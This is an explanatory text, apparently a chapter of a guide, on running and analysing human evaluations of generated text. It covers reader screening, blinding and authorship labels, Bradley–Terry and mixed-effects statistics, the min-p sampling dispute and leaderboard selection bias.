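Experts are not always necessary. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites evidence that crowd workers can judge some qualities of a summary adequately but struggle to judge usefulness and repetition. Experts also cannot replace intended users on every question. An editor can judge whether a summary is accurate, but a study has to ask the intended users whether they find it clear.

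More recent studies have looked at readers who know both the subject and the technology. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with machine-learning expertise, all of whom had used language models. Some had to say whether an abstract was written by a person, generated by a model, or written by a person and edited by a model. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, or 36%, where guessing would give 33%. They recognised only 3 of the 33 fully generated abstracts and attributed 20 to a human author. With only 98 judgements, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the three types apart, but expertise clearly did not make the task easy.

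Practice with generated text may help readers recognize it more than knowledge of the subject does. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues in which people who often used language models for writing were better at spotting generated news. A developer should ask readers how often they use these models and check whether frequent users answer differently.

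### What papers say about their readers

Published studies often leave out the information needed to judge whether their readers were suitable. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. It recorded which details the papers gave about each of 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
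|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited readers | 90.4% |
| Readers' level of expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items judged | 86.0% |
| Whether the instructions are available | 34.1% |
| Readers' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Readers' training | 18.7% |

Papers usually say that the readers were crowd workers or students, but seldom say whether they spoke the language well or had practised the task. Reporting was worse when researchers used people to evaluate a model than when they used them to build a dataset. It improved over the period, but with no clear jump after a reporting checklist was introduced in 2022.

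A language model extracted these details from the papers. It matched a hand-checked sample around 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. Agreement was lower for recruitment and expertise, so the top two figures are less certain. The researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for mentions of human judgment, and such papers may describe their methods better than most. Some studies may have attended to details that their papers don't report, but readers can't check this.

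### Screening readers and checking their attention

Crowd platforms let researchers select workers by approval rate, the share of their past tasks that clients approved. This filter is weak because clients rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have an approval rate of at least 98%. In their study, requiring a 99% rate and 10,000 approved tasks barely changed the proportion of careless work. Workers' location made more difference. For the same human-written stories, workers from countries where English is not the main language rated coherence 3.45 out of 5 on average, while workers from English-speaking countries gave averages of 3.92 to 4.11.

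Karpinska and colleagues measured reading time as the interval between one submission and the next, because the platform's own timer is unreliable when workers open several tasks at once. One worker averaged 360 seconds per story by the platform's timer but had a median of 13 seconds by the new measure, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. The researchers then removed everyone with a median below 40 seconds, which discarded 42% of ratings on average and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. In one experiment, this raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33. A filter that changes ratings this much can decide a close comparison, so researchers should set the cut-off before they see which system it favours.

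Attention checks are questions that anyone who has read the text can answer. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) included one in every task and discarded the responses of workers who failed it. According to *COMPASS* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues hid one check among eleven questions about filling gaps in stories, and workers answered it little better than chance. Researchers can also check attention by asking readers to explain their choices in writing. Clark and colleagues did this and rejected 18.6% of participants, for reasons such as copying from the task or giving vague or contradictory explanations.

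Readers who let a chatbot answer for them are harder to catch than readers who skip the text. Attention checks and requests for explanations are meant to expose people who do not read, but a language model would probably pass most of them because it processes the text and can write a specific, fluent justification. Its answers would bias the results rather than just add random noise, because they would reflect a model's preferences while appearing to be people's. If the model is related to one of the systems under comparison, it may also favour that system.

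Akpinar and colleagues asked their readers not to use language models, which is sensible but relies on honesty. Developers can reduce the temptation by collecting clicks instead of long written answers and by paying enough for careful reading. They can also supervise some readers and compare their answers with those of the rest. A large difference would be a warning that unsupervised readers may have used models, although supervision can change people's answers in other ways.

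### Choosing the prompts and outputs

The texts should come from the kind of requests that the generator will receive. A random sample from real use is the simplest choice, provided that users have agreed to it. Public collections are easier to obtain but are often biased. *TuringAdvice* (2020) used 200 requests for advice that people had posted on Reddit in the previous two weeks, so a model trained before then could not have seen them. But the posts were chosen from popular ones, which are probably more dramatic than the average request.

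Recent texts are harder to use as human writing for comparison, since a model may have helped to write them. Akpinar and colleagues avoided this by taking abstracts from October 2019 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. But the model they used to generate the other abstracts may have been trained on the human ones.

Most sampling methods involve chance, so one output per prompt may show a system at its best or worst. Karpinska and colleagues generated three stories for each of their 200 prompts. Suppose a developer compares two systems on $n$ prompts and draws $m$ outputs from each system per prompt. Leaving aside disagreement between readers, the variance of the average difference in ratings is

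$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_o^2}{nm}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is how much one system's true advantage varies from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_o^2$ is how much the difference varies between repeated draws for the same prompt. Extra outputs per prompt reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. If both variances are 0.25, 100 prompts with one output each give a variance of 0.005, while 50 prompts with two outputs each give 0.0075. For the same amount of reading, more prompts therefore give a more precise estimate of the average. Repeated outputs are useful when the developer also wants to know how consistent a system is.

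The comparison is fair only if the developer has put equal effort into tuning each system, which identical settings do not guarantee. Clark and colleagues gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 the same three example texts and the same temperature, but they acknowledge that people did not usually use GPT-2 this way. Their results show how the two models behave under those conditions, but GPT-2 might have done better under others. A developer choosing a product should instead make the same number of attempts to find a good prompt and settings for each system, using texts that will not appear in the study.

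A random sample also contains few of the rare cases in which systems differ most. Researchers can correct this by balancing the sample, as Pham and colleagues did when they chose texts with a wide range of errors. Balancing helps researchers study what readers notice, but it distorts the average. Suppose summariser A wins 60% of comparisons with summariser B on ordinary articles and 30% on highly technical ones. If half the articles in the sample are technical, A wins 45% overall and appears worse, but if only 10% of the articles users read are technical, A would win 57% in real use and be the better choice. The developer can calculate the 57% figure from the balanced sample by weighting the result for each type of article by its share in real use.

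Weighting cannot correct for someone choosing the sample by looking at the outputs. Miletić and Falk had a model revise 3,000 passages from scientific papers and ranked them by how much the original and the revision differed in style and meaning. From the top 300 they picked 200 by hand, leaving out noisy texts and those with obvious traces of the model. This was reasonable for a pilot on how style affects readers, but it probably makes the revisions look more distinctive and cleaner than the ones a scientist would typically get.

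### Blinding, order and presentation

Blinding means hiding which system produced a text. Freitag and colleagues removed the names of the systems and gave each translator the documents and systems in a different random order. They also used separate groups for ratings and error marking, so nobody's rating could influence their later marks. The person who decides which readers to exclude should not know which system produced each text either, since many exclusions are judgment calls.

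Random order matters even when readers see all the versions together. In the abstracts experiment, each reader answered detailed questions about one version, then saw all three and chose a favourite. Akpinar and colleagues found that readers chose the version they had already studied only 22% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Close reading may have made that version's faults more visible. The researchers rotated the versions with a Latin square, which puts each version in each position equally often, so the effect did not disadvantage any one kind of abstract. In a pairwise comparison, developers can avoid this effect by asking for the overall choice before any detailed questions.

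Readers should also evaluate text from all the systems during the same period. When Karpinska and colleagues repeated a task on three days with new workers each time, the same human-written stories received average relevance ratings of 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46. A developer who tested the old version of a model on the first day and the new one on the third could have mistaken this drop for a change in quality.

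Formatting can give away the source of a text or make it look better organised. Some of Miletić and Falk's readers took bullet lists and punctuation as signs of a language model. Akpinar and colleagues corrected mathematical symbols in the model's abstracts by hand, so that typesetting faults would not count against them. This kind of cleaning is right if the study is about wording, but bullet lists and broken symbols should stay in if users will see them, because they are then part of the product.

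### Authorship labels

Telling readers that a model wrote a text is a separate decision from hiding the systems' names. Abel and Johnson found that an AI label lowered ratings of a story, while Todasco and Cesare found no systematic change. Akpinar and colleagues, by contrast, reported that readers of research abstracts expressed more trust when they knew how each one was produced.

Half of their readers learned whether each abstract was human-written, model-edited or model-generated. The other half had to guess. Readers then rated their agreement with statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" from −2 to 2. The estimated averages for trust were:

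| Type of abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Model-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Model-generated | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust for all three types, but the two groups' averages for generated abstracts are almost the same (0.54 and 0.51). They tested whether each average differed from zero, not whether the groups differed from each other. Only the 0.54 differed significantly from zero, which is not evidence that disclosure raised trust. The differences for the other two types are large enough to be interesting, but they need a direct test.

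Asking the guessing group whether a model was involved may have made those readers suspicious, and many of their comments were about finding signs of a model. The experiment therefore compares disclosure with a guessing task, and blind readers who never had to think about authorship might have given different ratings. Participants' attitudes may also have affected the results, since about 39% belonged to a group that viewed language models positively and strongly supported disclosure. These readers may have regarded a label as a sign of honesty.

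Telling readers the source of each abstract also affected which one they preferred. Among readers who were told, 55% chose the model-edited version, while those who had to guess showed no significant preference.

In Miletić and Falk's pilot, twenty researchers in language technology each compared 20 pairs of unlabelled passages, one original and one revised by GPT-3.5. Two readers judged each pair on a four-point scale from "strongly A" to "strongly B". On a scale from −2 to 2, the average preference for the revised text was 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness. The trustworthiness result narrowly missed statistical significance. The preferences were modest, and readers liked the original better in a substantial share of pairs.

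In later interviews with five of the readers, most said they had a guess about which text the model had revised, so removing the label did not stop them from thinking about it. Their attitudes to AI-assisted writing were generally negative, although the ratings from all twenty readers favoured it on average. Asking people whether they like AI-assisted writing is therefore a poor substitute for having them read and rate it.

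In most comparisons between generators, every text should carry the label that users will eventually see. If the product will carry no label, researchers should leave the texts unlabeled and should not ask readers to guess the source until they have finished judging.

### An example protocol for comparing two summarisers

Suppose a newspaper wants to choose between summarisers A and B for its app, which shows a short summary under each headline. Many subscribers read only the summary. The editors want the summariser that subscribers prefer, as long as it does not make more serious errors than the other. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real study should instead calculate the sample size it needs to detect a worthwhile difference.

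| Decision | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | "If you had time to read only one of these summaries, which would you choose?" with an "equal" option | It matches how subscribers use the app, and indifference does not become a vote |
| Main readers | 120 subscribers, invited at random from active users of the app | They are the intended users, and volunteers from a crowd platform may want something else from a summary |
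| Expert readers | Three editors who did not work on either system | Subscribers cannot spot an error without reading the article |
| Reader details | Language proficiency, age group, how often they use chatbots | The editors can see whom the result covers and whether frequent chatbot users differ |
| Articles | 200 drawn at random from the past month, after both models' training ended | The mix of topics matches real use, and neither model has seen the articles |
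| Outputs | Two summaries per article from each system, making 400 pairs | One lucky or unlucky draw has less influence, and the editors can see how consistent each system is |
| Tuning | Ten prompts tried for each system on 30 other articles, with a target of 60 to 80 words | Neither system gets more effort, and similar lengths prevent a preference for the longer text from deciding the result |
| Workload | Ten pairs per subscriber, each about a different article, with three subscribers per pair | This gives 1,200 judgments in short sessions, and nobody judges the same article twice |
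| Order | Articles in random order, with A on the left half of the time | Fatigue and a habit of choosing one side affect both systems equally |
| Presentation | The app's own layout, without system names, and with its "AI-generated" label on both summaries | Subscribers judge what they will actually see, and the label is the same for A and B |
| Attention check | One extra pair in which one summary belongs to a different article | Anyone who reads the headline and both summaries can find the right one |
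| Reading time | Exclude anyone with a median below 15 seconds per pair | A pair has at least 120 words, so this means reading 480 words a minute or more and still making a choice |
| AI-assisted answers | A request not to use chatbots, answers by click only, and 20 of the subscribers supervised by video call | Clicking is easier than consulting a chatbot, and the supervised group provides a comparison |
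| Error check | Two editors mark errors in one summary per system for 100 of the articles, with the article beside it | A popular summary may still be wrong, and a second editor catches some of what the first misses |
| Timing | All judgments within one week, with both systems in every session | A change in who takes part from day to day cannot favour one system |
| Exclusions | Rules written down beforehand, and applied by someone who does not know which system is which | Nobody can choose the rule that helps a favourite |
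| Decision rule | Choose the system with the higher win rate unless the editors find more major errors in it | The editors settle the balance between preference and accuracy before they know the result |

If the newspaper can collect only half as many judgments, it should keep all 200 articles and use one summary from each system per article. Halving the number of articles would save just as much reading but make the estimate less precise. The error check should stay at full size, because serious errors may be rare and a smaller sample could easily contain none.

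## Estimating preferences from readers' answers

If one summariser wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the 60% describes those 100 answers exactly. The developer wants to know how often it would win with other readers and other prompts, which requires an estimate with a margin of error. Most researchers leave out the margin. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of text-generation papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024.

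### Averaging ratings

If the $N$ ratings behind a mean opinion score are independent and have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{N}$, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean. With 100 ratings, a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 1, the interval runs from 3.6 to 4.0.

Ratings from a perception study are rarely independent. A strict reader gives low ratings to everything, and a confusing article tends to produce summaries that everyone rates low. Readers and prompts can also affect the comparison between systems, since some readers like system B more than others do, and B may be better on some prompts than on others. A mixed-effects model separates these sources of variation. For the rating that reader $i$ gives to system $k$'s text for prompt $j$, it assumes

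$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \beta x_k + (u_i + a_i x_k) + (v_j + b_j x_k) + e_{ijk}$$

Here $x_k$ is 0 for system A and 1 for system B, so $\mu$ is A's average rating and $\beta$ is B's average advantage, the quantity the developer wants to know. The term $u_i$ is how lenient reader $i$ is, and $a_i$ is how much more than average that reader favours B. The terms $v_j$ and $b_j$ are the corresponding terms for prompt $j$, and $e_{ijk}$ is the remaining variation in the rating. The model is "mixed" because it estimates $\beta$ as a fixed quantity but treats the readers and prompts as random samples from larger populations.

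Suppose $R$ readers each rate both systems on all $P$ prompts. The variance of the estimated advantage is then

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{RP}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the matching term in the model. With 10 readers, 50 prompts, invented variances of 0.25 for $a$ and $b$, and 1 for $e$, the standard error is 0.18. A developer who treated the 1,000 ratings as independent would get about 0.09 (if $u$ and $v$ each have a variance of 0.5), and would report an interval half as wide as it should be. Doubling the number of prompts reduces the standard error only to 0.17, while doubling the number of readers reduces it to 0.14, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten readers. In a study with a single prompt, the data contain no information about $\sigma_b^2$, and extra readers cannot make up for that.

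Averaging also treats the steps of the scale as equal. If every reader gives text A a 4, and half give text B a 5 and half a 3, both average 4. But if readers think the step from 4 to 5 matters more than the step from 3 to 4, they think B is better overall. Garces Arias and colleagues avoid this assumption. Their method ranks one system above another only if it has the higher expected quality under every numerical scale that is consistent with the ratings. They tried it on 50 prompts, each with one human continuation and five that a model had produced with different sampling methods, and concluded that the human text was at least as good as the model text. The only readers were two of the researchers, who rated the texts blind, so the study is better evidence for the method than for that conclusion. The method often leaves several systems unranked. For most developers, it is enough to report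 the mean and how many readers gave each rating.

### Turning comparisons into scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each text or system a score and assumes that the odds of winning a comparison depend only on the difference between two scores. If A has score $s_A$ and B has score $s_B$, the odds that A wins are $e^{s_A - s_B}$ to 1. Writing $P$ for the probability that A wins, the odds are $P/(1-P)$, so

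$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{s_A - s_B} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

When two systems have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, so analysts fix one system's score at zero and measure the others relative to it.

With two systems, the calculation fits on one line. A wins 60 comparisons out of 100, so the odds are 60 to 40 and the estimated score difference is $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of this difference is

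$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{40}} \approx 0.20$$

The 95% interval for the difference is $0.41 \pm 1.96 \times 0.20$, or from just above 0 to 0.81. Putting those values into the formula for $P$ gives a win rate between roughly 50% and 69%. A may therefore be much better than B or hardly better at all. An exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.057, so whether the result is significant at the 5% level depends on the method.

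With more than two systems, software finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The model can then predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 60 of 100. The estimated difference between A and C is $0.41 + 0.41$, which predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. The two standard errors combine to 0.29, so the 95% interval for that prediction runs from 56% to 80%. If the A–C comparison matters, it is better to collect it directly, because 200 direct comparisons between closely matched systems give a standard error of about 0.14, half as large as 200 comparisons split between A–B and B–C.

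### Ties, cycles and length

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. In the study of simplified scientific summaries, readers made 92 judgments of naturalness, choosing the simplified version 36 times, the original 14 times, and "no difference" 42 times. The simplified version wins 72% of the time if the analyst drops the ties and 62% if each tie counts as half a win. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a result is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't say how it handled ties.

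An extension that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970 keeps the ties as a third outcome:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B} + \nu\, e^{(s_A+s_B)/2}}$$

The parameter $\nu$ measures how readily readers call two texts equal. In this example it is 1.87, and the score difference is $\ln(36/14) = 0.94$. With these values, the model reproduces the observed proportions, with the simplified version winning 39% of comparisons, losing 15% and tying in 46%. Nearly half of readers see no difference, and most of the rest favour the simplified version.

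The model also cannot represent cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and misses all three preferences. Comparing predicted with observed win rates reveals the problem. With 100 comparisons per pair, a chi-squared test would reject the model (p < 0.001). Cycles can occur because readers attend to different qualities in different pairs, or because the data combine groups of readers with opposing preferences.

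Length and formatting can enter the model as covariates, meaning measured properties whose effect the analysis estimates alongside the scores:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = s_A - s_B + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B)$$

If $x$ is the length of a text, $\gamma$ is how much extra length helps it win, and the scores describe how the systems would compare at equal length. Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, ranks language models using the votes of visitors who compare answers from two unnamed models. In 2024 its operators introduced "style control", which adds length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the statistical model in this way.

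The length experiment in *JudgmentBench* allows the same kind of adjustment. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the score differences from its two conditions average 0.30, which corresponds to a win rate of about 58% for the excellent outputs at equal length. The original comparisons alone could not have provided this estimate, because the better output was nearly always longer, and a regression can separate quality from length only if the two vary at least partly independently.

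A ranking adjusted for style is not automatically fairer, because a good answer sometimes needs the extra length. Reporting the ranking with and without the adjustment shows how much of a system's lead is associated with style. The developer can then read some of the longer answers to see whether the extra text is useful.

### Agreement between readers

Researchers usually report how far their readers agreed. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical answers, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

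$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reader gave answers at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two readers each mark 90 of 100 summaries as acceptable and agree on 86 of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82, so kappa is only 0.22. If each had accepted 50 of the 100, chance agreement would be 50 and the same 86 would give a kappa of 0.72. Kappa therefore depends heavily on the mix of texts, and two studies with different mixes can report very different values for equally careful readers.

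Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of readers, allows for missing answers, and can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. It differs from the alpha that Chan and colleagues reported, which compares questions rather than readers.

An average rating can be useful even when individual readers agree little. If two readers' ratings of the same texts correlate at 0.3, the averages from two separate groups of ten readers should correlate at about 0.81, because individual differences partly cancel out. The average is still hard to interpret. Readers may disagree because some were careless or because they want different things, and the correlation between readers is the same in both cases.

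High agreement does not show that a measurement is valid. If a summary gives the wrong date and nobody has the article, every reader may call it accurate. Readers who all pick the longer text also agree perfectly. Removing readers who disagree with the majority, or training them until they agree, raises the agreement coefficient whether or not the majority was right. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the ratings, for example from an expert who compares the summary with its source.

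### How many judgments to collect

A developer can work out the necessary number of judgments before starting by choosing the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose that is a win rate of 55% instead of 50%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent comparisons is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}\right)^2}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 780$$

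The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a win rate of 60% against 50% takes only about 195. A study with 100 comparisons would detect a true win rate of 60% only about half the time.

The figure of 780 assumes that every comparison comes from a different reader. When each reader gives $m$ answers, the developer must multiply it by the design effect:

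$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how much more similar answers from the same reader are than answers from different readers. If each reader gives 20 answers and $\rho$ is 0.1, then $D = 1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, and the study needs about 2,270 comparisons from 114 readers. If the study collected only 780 comparisons this way, they would give about as much information as 270 independent ones.

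The newspaper in the example protocol planned 1,200 judgments, ten from each of 120 subscribers. With the same correlation, the design effect is 1.9, so the study provides as much information as about 630 independent comparisons, enough to detect a win rate of about 55.6%. Collecting several judgments of the same article would further reduce the effective number of comparisons. The correlation is seldom known in advance, so the newspaper could estimate it from a small pilot or assume a pessimistically high value.

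### The dispute over min-p sampling

A dispute about min-p sampling shows how much the analysis can change the conclusion. Min-p sampling excludes tokens that are improbable compared with the most likely one. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed it to make text more varied without making it incoherent, and was presented as an oral at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Part of its evidence was a perception study in which 54 readers rated sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The researchers had excluded another 16 people who failed attention checks. A model wrote all the stories from the prompt "Write me a creative story?" at three temperatures and two diversity levels.

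The paper originally reported that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings" and that the difference was statistically significant. Top-p, the established alternative, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen value.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the published data. They found that readers had also rated stories from standard sampling, which excludes no tokens. These ratings made up a third of the total, and the paper had not mentioned them. Nguyen and colleagues later added them to their table of averages, shown here with quality first and diversity second:

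| Diversity level | Temperature | Standard | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 7.55 / 7.08 | 5.96 / 2.40 | 7.06 / 5.83 |
| Low | 2 | 7.76 / 7.66 | 5.43 / 1.83 | 7.62 / 6.91 |
| Low | 3 | 6.75 / 7.04 | 5.75 / 2.25 | 7.74 / 7.60 |
| High | 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| High | 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| High | 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

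The omission mattered because, at the low diversity level, standard sampling beat min-p on both measures at temperatures 1 and 2. Min-p was therefore not consistently better than standard sampling, the simplest alternative.

The original test had a separate problem. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that the min-p researchers publicly confirmed pooling the ratings from all settings and both measures into one t-test. Such a test can show only that min-p scored higher on average, not that it scored higher in every setting. The average also depended heavily on the choice to set top-p to 0.1 at the low level. That value is so strict that the program nearly always takes the most likely token and writes almost the same story each time. In the table, the six low-level differences between min-p and top-p account for about 90% of the total difference across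 all twelve.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore ran separate tests at the high diversity level, which the min-p researchers had told them to focus on. They ran 12 tests, one for each combination of two measures, three temperatures and two rival methods. Five gave a p-value below 0.05, but 12 independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one such result even if there are no real differences. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.004. Only min-p's advantage in quality over standard sampling at temperature 3 passed.

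Different claims about min-p need different tests:

| Claim | Suitable test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p scored higher than top-p on average over the settings tried | One pooled test | Significant, but mostly because of one top-p setting |
| Min-p scored higher than a rival somewhere at the high level | Twelve tests with a Bonferroni correction | Supported in one of 12 |
| Min-p scored higher than both rivals everywhere at the high level | All 12 tests must succeed | Not supported, since the largest p-value was 0.378 |

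The reanalysis does not show that the methods are equal. Min-p had the highest average in all six cells at the high level, and the tests that did not reach significance may have had too few readers to detect a difference. The Bonferroni result also depends on which tests the analyst counts. The original claim compared min-p only with top-p, and if the correction covered just those six tests, one would pass (diversity at temperature 1, p = 0.006).

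Every reader saw the same three stories for each setting, all from one prompt, and neither side's tests can correct for this. More readers would make the ratings of those stories more precise, but would not show how readers would rate other stories generated with the same settings. Standard sampling has no diversity level, so its "low" and "high" scores at temperature 1 come from the same generator, yet they differed by 0.41 in quality and 0.58 in diversity. Min-p's lead over top-p in quality at the high diversity level was between 0.23 and 0.46, so different stories or different neighbouring texts could account for it.

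The original paper stated that readers frequently found min-p's stories more coherent and creative. Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the readers' written comments by preferred method. They found that more readers preferred standard sampling than min-p, and that min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p.

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study. They explained that the first study's software had applied temperature after excluding tokens, which weakens both min-p and top-p. They switched to software that applies temperature first, recruited readers with experience of judging AI output, used more common top-p values, and replaced the three short samples with one complete story. They also told readers to penalise incoherence, because readers in the first study had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a visibly incoherent passage.

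The differences were now large at high temperatures. At temperature 3, min-p (set to 0.1) scored 5.80 for quality and top-p (set to 0.9) scored 1.23. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p had clear advantages only at temperatures where its own scores were lower than at temperature 1, so someone who wants the best story gains nothing by choosing it. The scores largely support this. Min-p's best quality score was 7.57 and top-p's was 7.37, a difference smaller than the standard error of the min-p score alone.

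The critics also think one figure in the results is wrong. The table gives min-p a diversity score of 7.80 at temperature 2, the highest in the study, but the critics got 5.80 from the published data. The revised paper still prints 7.80. The diversity ratings also could not measure how much a method's stories differ from one another, because there was only one story per setting.

In their revised paper, the min-p researchers accept part of the criticism. They no longer write that min-p scored higher "across all settings" in the first study, and they describe its advantage as strongest at higher temperatures. They acknowledge that the three-story samples were limited and that absolute quality may be lower at high temperatures than at the best low-temperature settings. They still conclude that min-p is better in both quality and diversity, and they maintain that the second study confirms its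 main benefit, keeping text coherent at temperatures where other methods fail. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the data weakly suggest a benefit at higher temperatures and that new evidence could change their view.

The two sides disagree less about the data than about how to describe it. Min-p preserves the quality of a story at temperatures too high for other methods. The studies don't show that readers prefer min-p to top-p when each is at its best setting, which is the comparison that matters to a developer who can choose the temperature.

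### Choosing which results to report

The min-p paper also reported win rates from a creative writing test judged by a language model instead of people. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper gave the higher of two results for min-p (52.01% instead of 50.14%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07% instead of 50.43%). The revised paper gives the higher figure for top-p. The 95% intervals extended almost four percentage points either side, so the differences were too small to mean much, but the choice of results made min-p look better. Min-p was also tested with about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as standard sampling, which gave it more chances to score well by luck.

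Selection can have a larger effect on a public leaderboard. Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticised Chatbot Arena for letting some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately in the months leading up to the release of Llama 4.

To estimate the advantage from luck alone, suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions and each receives 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength. The standard error of each score is about 11 points on the leaderboard's scale, where a Bradley–Terry difference of 0.41 is about 70 points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average two standard errors above the true value, so the chosen version would appear about 22 points better than it is. A system that really wins 50% of the time would then appear to win 53%.

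The operators disputed parts of the analysis, replying that they invite all providers to submit more models and publish a score only for the model that a provider releases. But if the provider chose that model for its score, the published score is still biased unless the operators replace the votes that the provider used to choose with new ones, or collect so many new votes that the old ones hardly count. Some of the 27 versions will probably also suit the site's visitors better than others, and a company that can test more versions is more likely to find a better one. This advantage is real and will persist in new votes, but it is specific to the people and prompts on the site.

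In a smaller study, the developer can prevent the problem by reporting every version tested and using the final retest in the working cycle to estimate the chosen version's win rate.

### Repeating the study with new readers

An interval shows how much the result would vary if researchers ran the same study again with new readers and prompts. If a system won 60 of 100 comparisons, it could easily win anywhere from 46 to 74 in an identical second study. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, point out that results from identical experiments can differ because of the sample of texts or readers, or because of poor research practice. Only repeating the study can show whether the original interval was realistic.

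ReproHum, a multi-laboratory project, has tried to repeat published human evaluations of language technology. The team first struggled to find studies that anyone could repeat. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) describes problems so serious that the team rethought its entire design. Belz and colleagues estimated in 2023 that other researchers could repeat as few as 5% of papers without significant barriers, or 20% with help from the original researchers.

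The repetitions that went ahead had mixed results. In *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), new readers ranked three explanations of fact-checking verdicts for each of 40 inputs, and the results supported the original conclusions. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce an evaluation of how fluently a model continued a text. Their readers were more inclined to choose one system's text over the other's than the original readers had been. The researchers had limited information about the first study and no access to its readers or their individual answers, so they could not tell whether the people or the procedure had caused the difference.

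In *ReproHum #0729-04*, Mille and Lorandi asked four readers to rank pairs of summaries and found low agreement and high coefficients of variation. This coefficient is the standard deviation of the original and repeated results divided by their mean. For example, win rates of 60% and 50% have a coefficient of about 13%. But two studies with 100 comparisons each could differ by that much by chance, so a high coefficient from a small study does not prove that the original result was wrong.

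These projects cannot give a general success rate because there are too few of them and their selection depended too much on what could be repeated. They do show which records other researchers need. Dinkar and colleagues could not investigate the discrepancy because they did not have each reader's answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues found the missing third of the min-p ratings only because the min-p researchers had published their data. Developers should therefore keep every individual judgment, labelled with an anonymous reader ID, the prompt and the system, along with the generated texts and the analysis code. With only averages, other researchers cannot fit a mixed-effects model, recount the ties or check which results the analyst left out.

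## Inferring preference from reading behaviour and online votes

All these estimates depend on readers answering questions, which most chatbot users never do. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied. The few users who respond may also be unusually pleased or annoyed.

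Search engine developers infer what users prefer from their behaviour, known as implicit feedback, instead of asking them. A click on the third search result, for example, suggests that it looked better than the first two. Chatbot answers contain few links and users seldom click them, so researchers study where people look, how they move the mouse and which answers they vote for.

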